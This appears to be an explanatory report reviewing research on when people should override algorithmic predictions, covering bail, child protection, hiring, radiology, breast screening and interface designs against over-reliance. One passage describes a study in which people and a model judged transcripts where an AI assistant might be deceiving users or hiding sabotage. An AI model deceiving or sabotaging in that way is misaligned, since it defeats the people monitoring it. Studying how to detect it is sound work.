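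Stevenson's results show that a weak default can lose its effect within a few years. Because of selective labels, the results don't show whether individual overrides were right.

Alex Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with a moderate rating than for similar white defendants with the same rating. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the new policy more closely, which widened the racial gap across the state.

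Albright's comparison can't rule out that judges had information that justified some of these overrides. But the defendants had the same rating and similar cases, so the judges would have needed unrecorded reasons that applied more often to Black defendants, and bias seems at least as likely. A court can discover this kind of pattern by comparing override rates among people with the same rating, without knowing any outcomes.

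### A randomised trial of one judge's decisions

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is better evidence because it randomized whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in each case. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) found that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' behavior.

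Random assignment also makes it possible to compare error rates although some outcomes are missing. The judge can make two kinds of error. She can release someone who then misses court or commits a crime, which the court observes, or she can demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, which the court doesn't observe. The share of needless bail demands is

P(bail, would have behaved) = P(would have behaved) − P(released, behaved)

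The first term on the right is unknown, but chance makes it about the same in cases with and without the assessment, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each half. Without the assessment, the judge releases 800 people, of whom 640 behave and 160 don't. With it, she releases 780, of whom 630 behave and 150 don't. The assessment has prevented 10 bad releases and caused 10 needless bail demands, so the total number of errors is the same. We can calculate this without guessing how the people who got cash bail would have behaved.

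Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method in their 2025 analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, and found that the assessment did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Comparing her with the assessment alone is harder because, in both halves of the trial, she demanded bail from some people the assessment would have released. The data therefore give only a range for the assessment's errors, but that range supports the earlier finding that the assessment alone did worse than the judge.

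Two decision-makers can differ in accuracy only on the cases where they disagree. The judge must therefore have been right more often than the assessment in those cases, and she would have made more errors if she had been forced to follow it. This is one of the clearest results in favour of overrides, but it comes from one judge and a simple points scale.

### Most judges and a few good ones

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) examined overrides by many bail judges. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, the team used differences in leniency between judges to estimate how accurate each judge's overrides were, including those that kept people in jail. They had to extrapolate for people whom nearly every judge detained.

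One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. When there are only two possible answers, random overrides add errors unless the algorithm is wrong at least half the time. The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. The evidence suggests that they made better use of information the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to dramatic events, than the other judges did.

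The judge in Dane County may have belonged to this better minority, or her local assessment may have been easier to improve on. Either way, an average across all judges is a poor basis for a single rule, because banning overrides would waste the skill of the best judges and allowing every override would let the majority add errors.

A court could instead give more freedom to judges whose past overrides were accurate. It would need a long record for each judge, because a judge with no skill can be lucky over 20 or 30 cases. It should also test the judges it selects on new cases, since some of them will have been selected because they were lucky.

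### Child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the system calculate some scores from wrong inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, used the fault as a natural experiment, recalculating the scores correctly and comparing them with the ones workers had seen.

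The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging because nobody had warned them or planted errors. They could see much of the family's history, which probably helped them notice when a score didn't fit.

The study is limited, though, because it counts a score as wrong only when it differs from the one the tool should have produced, and even a correctly calculated score can be a bad prediction. The workers' overrides brought their decisions closer to the correctly calculated scores. It is uncertain whether the overrides also protected more children, because the county learns much less about families it doesn't investigate.

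In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2025) measured harm more directly. In their randomised trial, child-protection workers could see an algorithm's risk score for only some reports of maltreatment. Access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries by roughly 30%. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigates the family, so this outcome avoids most of the selective labels problem. But such injuries are rare, which makes the size of the effect uncertain, and the measure leaves out neglect and other harm that doesn't lead to hospital treatment.

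The workers achieved this even though, with the tool, they became relatively more likely to investigate children with low scores and less likely to investigate those with high ones. Their notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on details of the allegation that it didn't cover. The tool would look like a failure if judged, as is usual, by how often workers agreed with it, but children seem to have been safer. The rate of agreement with a model, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how good people's decisions are.

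### Hiring

Hiring is a useful comparison because companies can see how long their recruits stay. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. The researchers then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was still available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had mostly been using good private information, their workers should have stayed longer.

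The firms never learned how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. But managers sometimes hired a green applicant whom they had passed over earlier, and these workers tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. This is only a partial check, because the green applicants who were hired later may have been better than those who were never hired.

Managers may also have cared about something other than how long people stay. An exception would be reasonable if a yellow applicant left sooner but worked faster. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no sign of this where they had data on output.

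### Mistakes and different aims

The question is harder to answer in court, where judges have good reasons to depart from a prediction. In 2002 Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of certain non-violent felonies, so that those least likely to reoffend could avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

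Part of the reason was age. Young people got higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges were systematically lenient to them. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less to blame, so a judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may still accept that the defendant is likely to reoffend.

Counting such decisions as prediction errors makes judges look worse than they are, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have done this. The scores could also achieve less than their designers hoped, because judges were unwilling to use one of the best predictors as the scores did.

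Researchers can partly separate leniency to the young from misjudgment of risk by comparing people of the same age. Suppose a judge sentences two 19-year-olds for similar thefts, and one has a 20% risk of reoffending and the other a 40% risk. Leniency to the young would explain short sentences for both, but not sending only the lower-risk one to prison. If she often does this without some other reason, such as a difference in the harm they caused, she is probably misjudging the risk.

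Spanish police records can create similar confusion. An officer may leave a woman's rating at low because the officer agrees with it, or because the officer doubts it but has no patrol available. The records look the same in both cases, although only the first reflects a judgement about risk. The police could ask officers to record the risk they believe a woman faces separately from the protection they can provide. A court could likewise let a judge record that she accepts a prediction but is departing from it for another reason, and exclude those cases when measuring how well she predicts.

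## Do people and models together outperform the better of the two?

The child-protection workers in Grimon and Mills's trial did better with a risk score than without one, but the trial didn't test how the score would have done alone. A model's advice can improve people's decisions and still leave them worse than the model's own. If, for example, a doctor is right in 75% of cases alone and in 84% with advice from a model that is right in 90%, patients would be better off with the model alone.

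*Complementarity* is a stricter standard that requires the joint result to beat both the human alone and the model alone. In this example, it would have to be above 90%. If a hospital will always have a doctor decide, it only needs to know whether the model's advice improves her decisions. If it could let the model decide alone, it also needs to know whether the doctor and model together do better than the model alone.

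### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks were scored differently, the paper expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, an effect of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points.

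On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depends heavily on which party is stronger. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both parties, by 0.46. Where the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review shows the difference well, because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks:

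| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another reason comes from the rule for overrides. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, people must be more than 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one for their overrides to help. If we treat both tasks as two-way choices with independent mistakes, someone who is right 81% of the time is 4.3 times as likely to be right as wrong, which is enough even if she can't tell when to trust herself. Someone who is right 55% of the time is only 1.2 times as likely to be right as wrong, so she would have to be more than twice as likely to keep her own view when it is right as when it is wrong.

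People who are more accurate than an AI don't always improve by using it. The judge in Dane County made fewer errors than the risk assessment, but seeing the assessment did not make her more accurate.

Comparing the combination with the better party is somewhat biased against the combination, because whichever party scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck. Suppose people and an AI are equally good, and an experiment measures each with a typical error of 3 percentage points. The higher of the two scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average, so an equally good combination will seem slightly worse. This could explain part of the average loss, but probably little of it where the AI was far ahead.

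A more important limitation is that a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in over 95% of the systems. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed an average gain of 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. The review is therefore strong evidence against expecting complementarity from advice, but it provides little evidence about dividing the work. It also doesn't cover tasks that neither people nor the AI could do alone.

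The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, as police, judges and radiologists mostly do. Combinations gained 0.19 when people produced something open-ended, such as text or images, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Results since then have mostly been similar. In a randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion*, doctors working through written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 works from 2023 to 2025, describes people relying so much on poor advice that they did worse than the AI alone. It also describes an exception, in which feedback that brought people's confidence into line with their accuracy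 helped them outperform both the AI and people working alone, though it required more mental effort.

### Combining answers by confidence

If people use advice badly, an organisation can collect the person's and the model's answers separately and use a rule to choose between them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model.

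Xu and colleagues left out one source on which the model was right 98.3% of the time, since people could add almost nothing there. On the remaining 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the most common answer among the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for choosing between the two by confidence were right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, or about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain could be zero.

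On 8.9% of questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy to about 78%. If people's mistakes had been independent of the model's, people would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of questions (0.499 × 0.311). People evidently tended to get the same questions wrong as the model.

The rules found very little of that 8.9% because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The rules therefore used the model's answer for 93% to 99% of all questions. In earlier work on fact-checking that the team cites, people scored closer to the model (80.6% against 87.7%), and the combination reached 89.3%.

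Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting answers that the model already had right, so it is weak evidence of complementarity. People improved by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance.

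Splitting the questions into smaller parts worked for some tasks but failed completely for deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model would produce subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. People who answered those subtasks had no chance to report what they might have noticed.

All of this applies to people without special expertise. Specialists would probably be right more often where the model is wrong, and might be better at recognizing those cases. But an experiment with radiologists shows that experts can also gain nothing from the model's advice.

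### Why predictions didn't help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues asked radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions in 324 past chest X-ray cases. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

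The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although the clinical history did. Confident predictions made the radiologists more accurate and uncertain ones made them less accurate, so the average showed no improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both judgements came from the same image. Suppose a patient initially has a 50% chance of having pneumonia, and a radiologist and an AI each arrive at odds of 3 to 1 that the patient has it. If they used independent evidence, the combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. But if they both reacted to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%, and a radiologist who treats the two judgements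 as independent will be overconfident.

These mistakes can make it better to give each case to one party. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases, and the AI is confident about 600 of them. The numbers of correct diagnoses might be:

| Who decides | 600 confident cases | 400 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 570 | 260 | 830 |
| Radiologist alone | 510 | 320 | 830 |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's prediction | 540 | 290 | 830 |
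| AI for confident cases, radiologist alone for the rest | 570 | 320 | 890 |

A radiologist who sees the AI's predictions closes half the gap to the AI's accuracy when the AI is more accurate than she is, and loses just as much when it is less accurate. Dividing the cases between the radiologist and the AI keeps the strengths of both. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded from their data that, unless someone can correct the mistakes, the best system assigns most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. This is much the same idea as CoDoC's referral rule.

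Like that rule, it depends on a useful confidence score. The X-ray model had one, but GPT-5-mini mostly did not. The radiologists in the experiment might also have learned to use the predictions better after months with the same system. But they would have had to learn how much its evidence overlapped with their own, which is hard to learn from ordinary work.

### Four ways to use AI in breast screening

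The largest medical tests of complete workflows combining people and AI come from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden, the PRAIM study in Germany, a partly automated programme in Spain and the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study all changed the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan, but they gave the AI different amounts of authority.

| Study | What the AI did | Who prevailed in a disagreement | What the study measured |
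|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose between one reader and two, and marked suspicious areas | The radiologists, with a default of recall for the riskiest 1% | Cancers found later, detection, recalls, workload |
| PRAIM | Labelled images as normal and warned radiologists who had cleared a suspicious one | The radiologists | Detection, recalls, biopsies, reading time |
| Spanish programme | Cleared low-risk images that nobody then read | The AI on those images, the radiologists on the rest | Detection, recalls, workload |
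| ScreenTrustCAD | Read every image alongside two radiologists | A consensus meeting of radiologists | Detection, recalls |

MASAI is the strongest of these because it randomly assigned more than 105,000 women and followed them for two years. Its AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, report that women in the top 1% of risk were recalled unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm. For those women, the trial followed the model by default.

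Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for two radiologists, with 44% fewer readings. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. The main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which are missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The result narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse.

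The raw counts are a reason for some caution about the extra detections. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, 76 more than the 262 found without it, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Unless chance hid a larger benefit, many of the additional cancers would not have appeared within two years. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may still save a woman's life, but it may also lead to treatment she never needed.

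The same problem affects *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening catches. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but it would still have reached 78.4% (338 out of 431) if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82. So most of the rise came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

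MASAI also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. It does show that AI and usually one radiologist can replace two radiologists without a clear loss, and probably with a gain. Jessie Gommers correctly told ecancer that the study does not support replacing staff, but the trial didn't test replacing them.

### The German safety net

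*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists still read every image, including those the AI labelled normal. If a radiologist cleared an image that the AI had classified as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed her the area and prompted her to reconsider. She could reject the alert.

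Radiologists received alerts for 2,233 examinations and rejected just over half of them. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. This is good evidence that the alerts helped radiologists, because each came after a radiologist had already judged the image to be clear. (The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.)

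A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, went further in keeping the first judgement independent, as its readers never saw the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers looked at the image again and decided whether to recall her.

The overall comparison in PRAIM is less certain than the alert figures because radiologists chose which images to read with AI, and they used it more on images that looked normal. After statistical adjustment for this, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were about the same. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways and found little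 sign of remaining bias, but randomising women, as MASAI did, avoids the problem.

More than half of the additional detections were of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance. PRAIM's published results don't include interval cancers, so they can't show whether the women were better off.

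### AI reading alone

No study in the table let an AI decide about every woman. ScreenTrustCAD came closest to measuring what would happen, because the AI and two radiologists each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The researchers could then count the results as if only some of the readers had taken part. The figures below convert the rates in Sossavi and colleagues' review:

| Readers | Cancers found per 10,000 women | Recalls per 10,000 women |
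|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 44.3 | 155 |
| Two radiologists | 45.0 | 293 |
| AI and one radiologist | 47.0 | 280 |
| AI and two radiologists | 48.4 | 310 |

The AI with one radiologist did better than two radiologists on both measures. Compared with the AI alone, the pair found 2.7 more cancers per 10,000 women but made 125 more recalls, or about 46 for each extra cancer. Whether the pair did better than the AI alone therefore depends on whether missing a cancer does more harm than about 46 extra recalls.

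Even this isn't a fair test of what the radiologist adds, because the AI's threshold could be lowered until it also recalled 280 women, and it might then find as many cancers as the pair, or more. A hospital that wants to test for complementarity should compare the AI and the pair at the same recall rate. The AI also didn't work alone in the study, since radiologists at the consensus meeting made the final recall decisions.

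In the Spanish programme, the AI alone cleared the mammograms it rated as low-risk, and two radiologists read the others with its support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that in a study of 31,301 women this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which Allegretto describes as acceptable under the study's own test, but the rise was too large to pass that test. For every 10,000 women, the programme found about 10 more cancers and recalled about 70 more women.

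The rise in recalls isn't typical of designs in which an AI sorts the images. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations and found that such designs detected as many cancers as two readers did, with 11% fewer recalls. Using the AI as one of the two readers also kept detection at the same level, but had no consistent effect on recalls. Like the tests of CoDoC, most of these studies were simulations on past records and have the same limits.

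### A checker in Kenyan clinics

An AI used in general practice usually depends on what the clinician has written down, whereas in screening it can read the same image as the radiologist. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a general-practice system at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A language model checked the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician made the final decision, even after a red signal.

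The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the files found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the checker. However, patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say afterwards that they felt better. Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit could be too small to show up in their answers. The checker may have led clinicians to write fuller notes, which would make their care look better to a reviewer. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, took part in the study.

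Korom and colleagues did not measure how the model would do without a clinician, but this matters less than it does in MASAI. Someone has to examine the child and notice that she is breathing too fast before a model can check the notes, so the clinic mainly needs to know whether the checker improves the clinician's decisions. The reviewers' findings suggest that it does, though only a larger study of patients' recovery could show that it improves their health.

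### What people can add as models improve

A better model leaves fewer errors for people to correct. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right on about 29% of the questions that the model got wrong. If the same were true of a model that errs in 5% of cases, people could correct at most 1.4% of all cases. They would lose more than that by overriding 2% of the model's right answers.

PRAIM gives a more realistic idea of what experts can still add. In the AI group, the system labelled 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among them, but also recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, with two readers, that is roughly 170 hours of reading for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6%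 when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

Without these readings, 20 women's cancers would have gone unnoticed, which is a strong objection to stopping the readings. But radiologists could find more cancers in the same hours by reading images for which the AI's result is uncertain, or by screening women who currently get no appointment. A programme with enough radiologists to do this work and continue the current readings has less reason to stop them.

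People are likely to add more where their information is different from the model's or they notice different things. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment benefited from clinical histories that the AI never saw. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were good at recognising attempts at manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. On the conversations about manipulation, people were right 83.3% of the time and the model 81.7%. The difference is one conversation out of 60, which is too small to show that people did more than match the model there.

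Some errors are also easier to see across many cases than in a single case. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%, although the AI raised slightly more false alarms. The team then ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones. A radiologist who reads one image at a time could easily miss such a change, but someone who compares the AI's recall rate from month to month would probably notice it and could adjust the threshold for every woman at once.

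## Can interface design and training reduce over-reliance?

A hospital that keeps a doctor in the decision can try to reduce her over-reliance on the model by withholding its advice until she has thought about the case, attaching reasons or a confidence figure to the advice, letting her practise on the model's mistakes, or rewarding her for being right. Researchers often judge such remedies by how often people still accept wrong advice. A remedy that made doctors distrust all advice would score well on that measure, so it also matters how often they still accept good advice.

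### Forced pauses

A *cognitive forcing function* is anything that interrupts a habitual way of deciding and makes a person think. The idea came to AI from medicine and aviation. Examples in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) include checklists and rules that make a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of pause online with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but in a quarter of cases it picked the wrong ingredient. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise.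 The three pauses did not differ significantly, so the table combines them:

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forced pause | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when it erred | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI erred | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 35% | 33% | 17% |

The pause clearly reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. For the whole answer, both ingredient and replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

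Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the pause must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Judging by the averages, people in those cases chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without a pause and 67% with one. The pause apparently made people reject more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the break-even rule from the beginning. Suppose a model errs in 10% of 1,000 cases, and a pause raises correct overrides from 30% to 45% of wrong outputs and mistaken overrides from 3% to 6% of right ones:

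without the pause: 70 wrong outputs left standing + 27 right ones spoiled = 97 errors

with the pause: 55 left standing + 54 spoiled = 109 errors

The pause corrects 15 more errors but adds 27. It would help only if the model erred in more than one case in six. The threshold is higher, at about one in five, on the rough figures from the meal experiment.

A hospital could instead pause only the cases in which the model's confidence is low. Suppose there are 200 such cases among the 1,000, and they contain 60 of the model's 100 errors. If the pause has the same effect on those 200 and the other 800 go through as before, the total number of errors falls from 97 to about 92. This requires a confidence score that identifies likely errors, and not every model has one.

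Participants rated the versions with pauses as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a hospital that chooses software by asking its staff may pick one that leads to more errors in those cases. With the pauses, fully correct answers to the misleading cases rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance.

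### Who answers first

Having the doctor answer before she sees the AI's answer is the easiest pause to fit into ordinary work. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. In the trial, 70 American doctors received written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, then compare its view with the doctor's and criticise both.

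Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

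This doesn't show that seeing the AI's advice first is safer. The AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Total scores also don't distinguish between accepting wrong advice and accepting right advice. When the AI went second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, which is the nearest thing to a measure of harm.

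In the trial, the AI also seems to have anchored on the doctor's answer when the doctor went first, despite its instructions. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants a real second opinion should have the software store the AI's answer before showing the AI the doctor's.

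In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), 59 trainee teachers predicted students' final grades. Answering before they saw the AI's advice made no significant difference to their errors, but it left them less confident in their decisions. Having people answer first therefore looks like a weak remedy on its own, although it still leaves a useful record of their own view.

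### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found little sign that people who see a model's reasons can tell good ones from bad. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the phrases in the review that supported the answer.

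Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence figure and 88% when they also saw an explanation. On beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. Such an explanation is an argument for the AI's answer, and it can persuade people even when the answer is wrong.

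Bansal and colleagues then had the AI argue for both possible answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with the uncertain advice less often, but they were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because those who doubted the AI's answer couldn't always work out a better one. Yet on beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when a person had written the two-sided explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure.

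Showing doctors an AI's searches and sources may also work mainly by making them more likely to accept its answers. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, doctors distrusted 4.6% of correct outputs from an AI that used tools visibly and 52.9% from one that didn't. They trusted 23.9% of the first AI's incorrect outputs and 27.4% of the second's, a much smaller difference. The two systems also gave different answers, so the display may not explain either gap.

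Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, identified when explanations do help. They treat checking as something people do when it is worth the effort. In its simplest form, a person will check if

*e* × *v* > *c*

where *e* is how often she thinks the AI is wrong, *v* is what she loses by missing an error, and *c* is the effort of checking. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes *c* small enough.

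To test this, they asked people which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference. On large ones, which took a lot of effort to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Their accuracy rose too, so they weren't simply rejecting more advice. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because following them was hard work. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

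The maze task was a favourable test for explanations because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake. A prediction about whether a man will attack his partner again offers no comparable mistake to look for. The officer could not verify a "low" rating even with a perfect account of how the software reached it.

She can easily check the answers that went into the rating, though. If the screen shows that the rating depends on "no previous threats", she can compare that with the file. Spain's new duty to tell each woman the main indicators in her case could allow the same kind of check, because the woman will know at once if one is wrong. Showing these answers is probably the most useful kind of explanation for a risk scale, although it won't reveal a bad prediction made from correct answers.

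### Showing uncertainty

Accurate confidence figures, unlike the inflated ones discussed earlier, should help people see when to check an AI's advice more carefully. In the meal experiment, participants who saw a notice of the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only its explanation.

A model can also withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, reports that this reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives, where the clinician misses a condition the patient has. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a message such as "no reliable prediction for this patient" would be safer than a blank space.

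*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in college admissions that measured how much a model's hidden uncertainty matters to experts. The researchers built two models to score applicants to a selective American university from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate and differed only in whether their training data covered one past admissions cycle or two, yet they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

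When officers saw the higher of an applicant's two scores, the applicant's chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so the relative increase was about a tenth, and the margin of error includes an increase of about a quarter. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that this arbitrary variation left the officers' decisions largely unaffected may therefore be slightly too strong.

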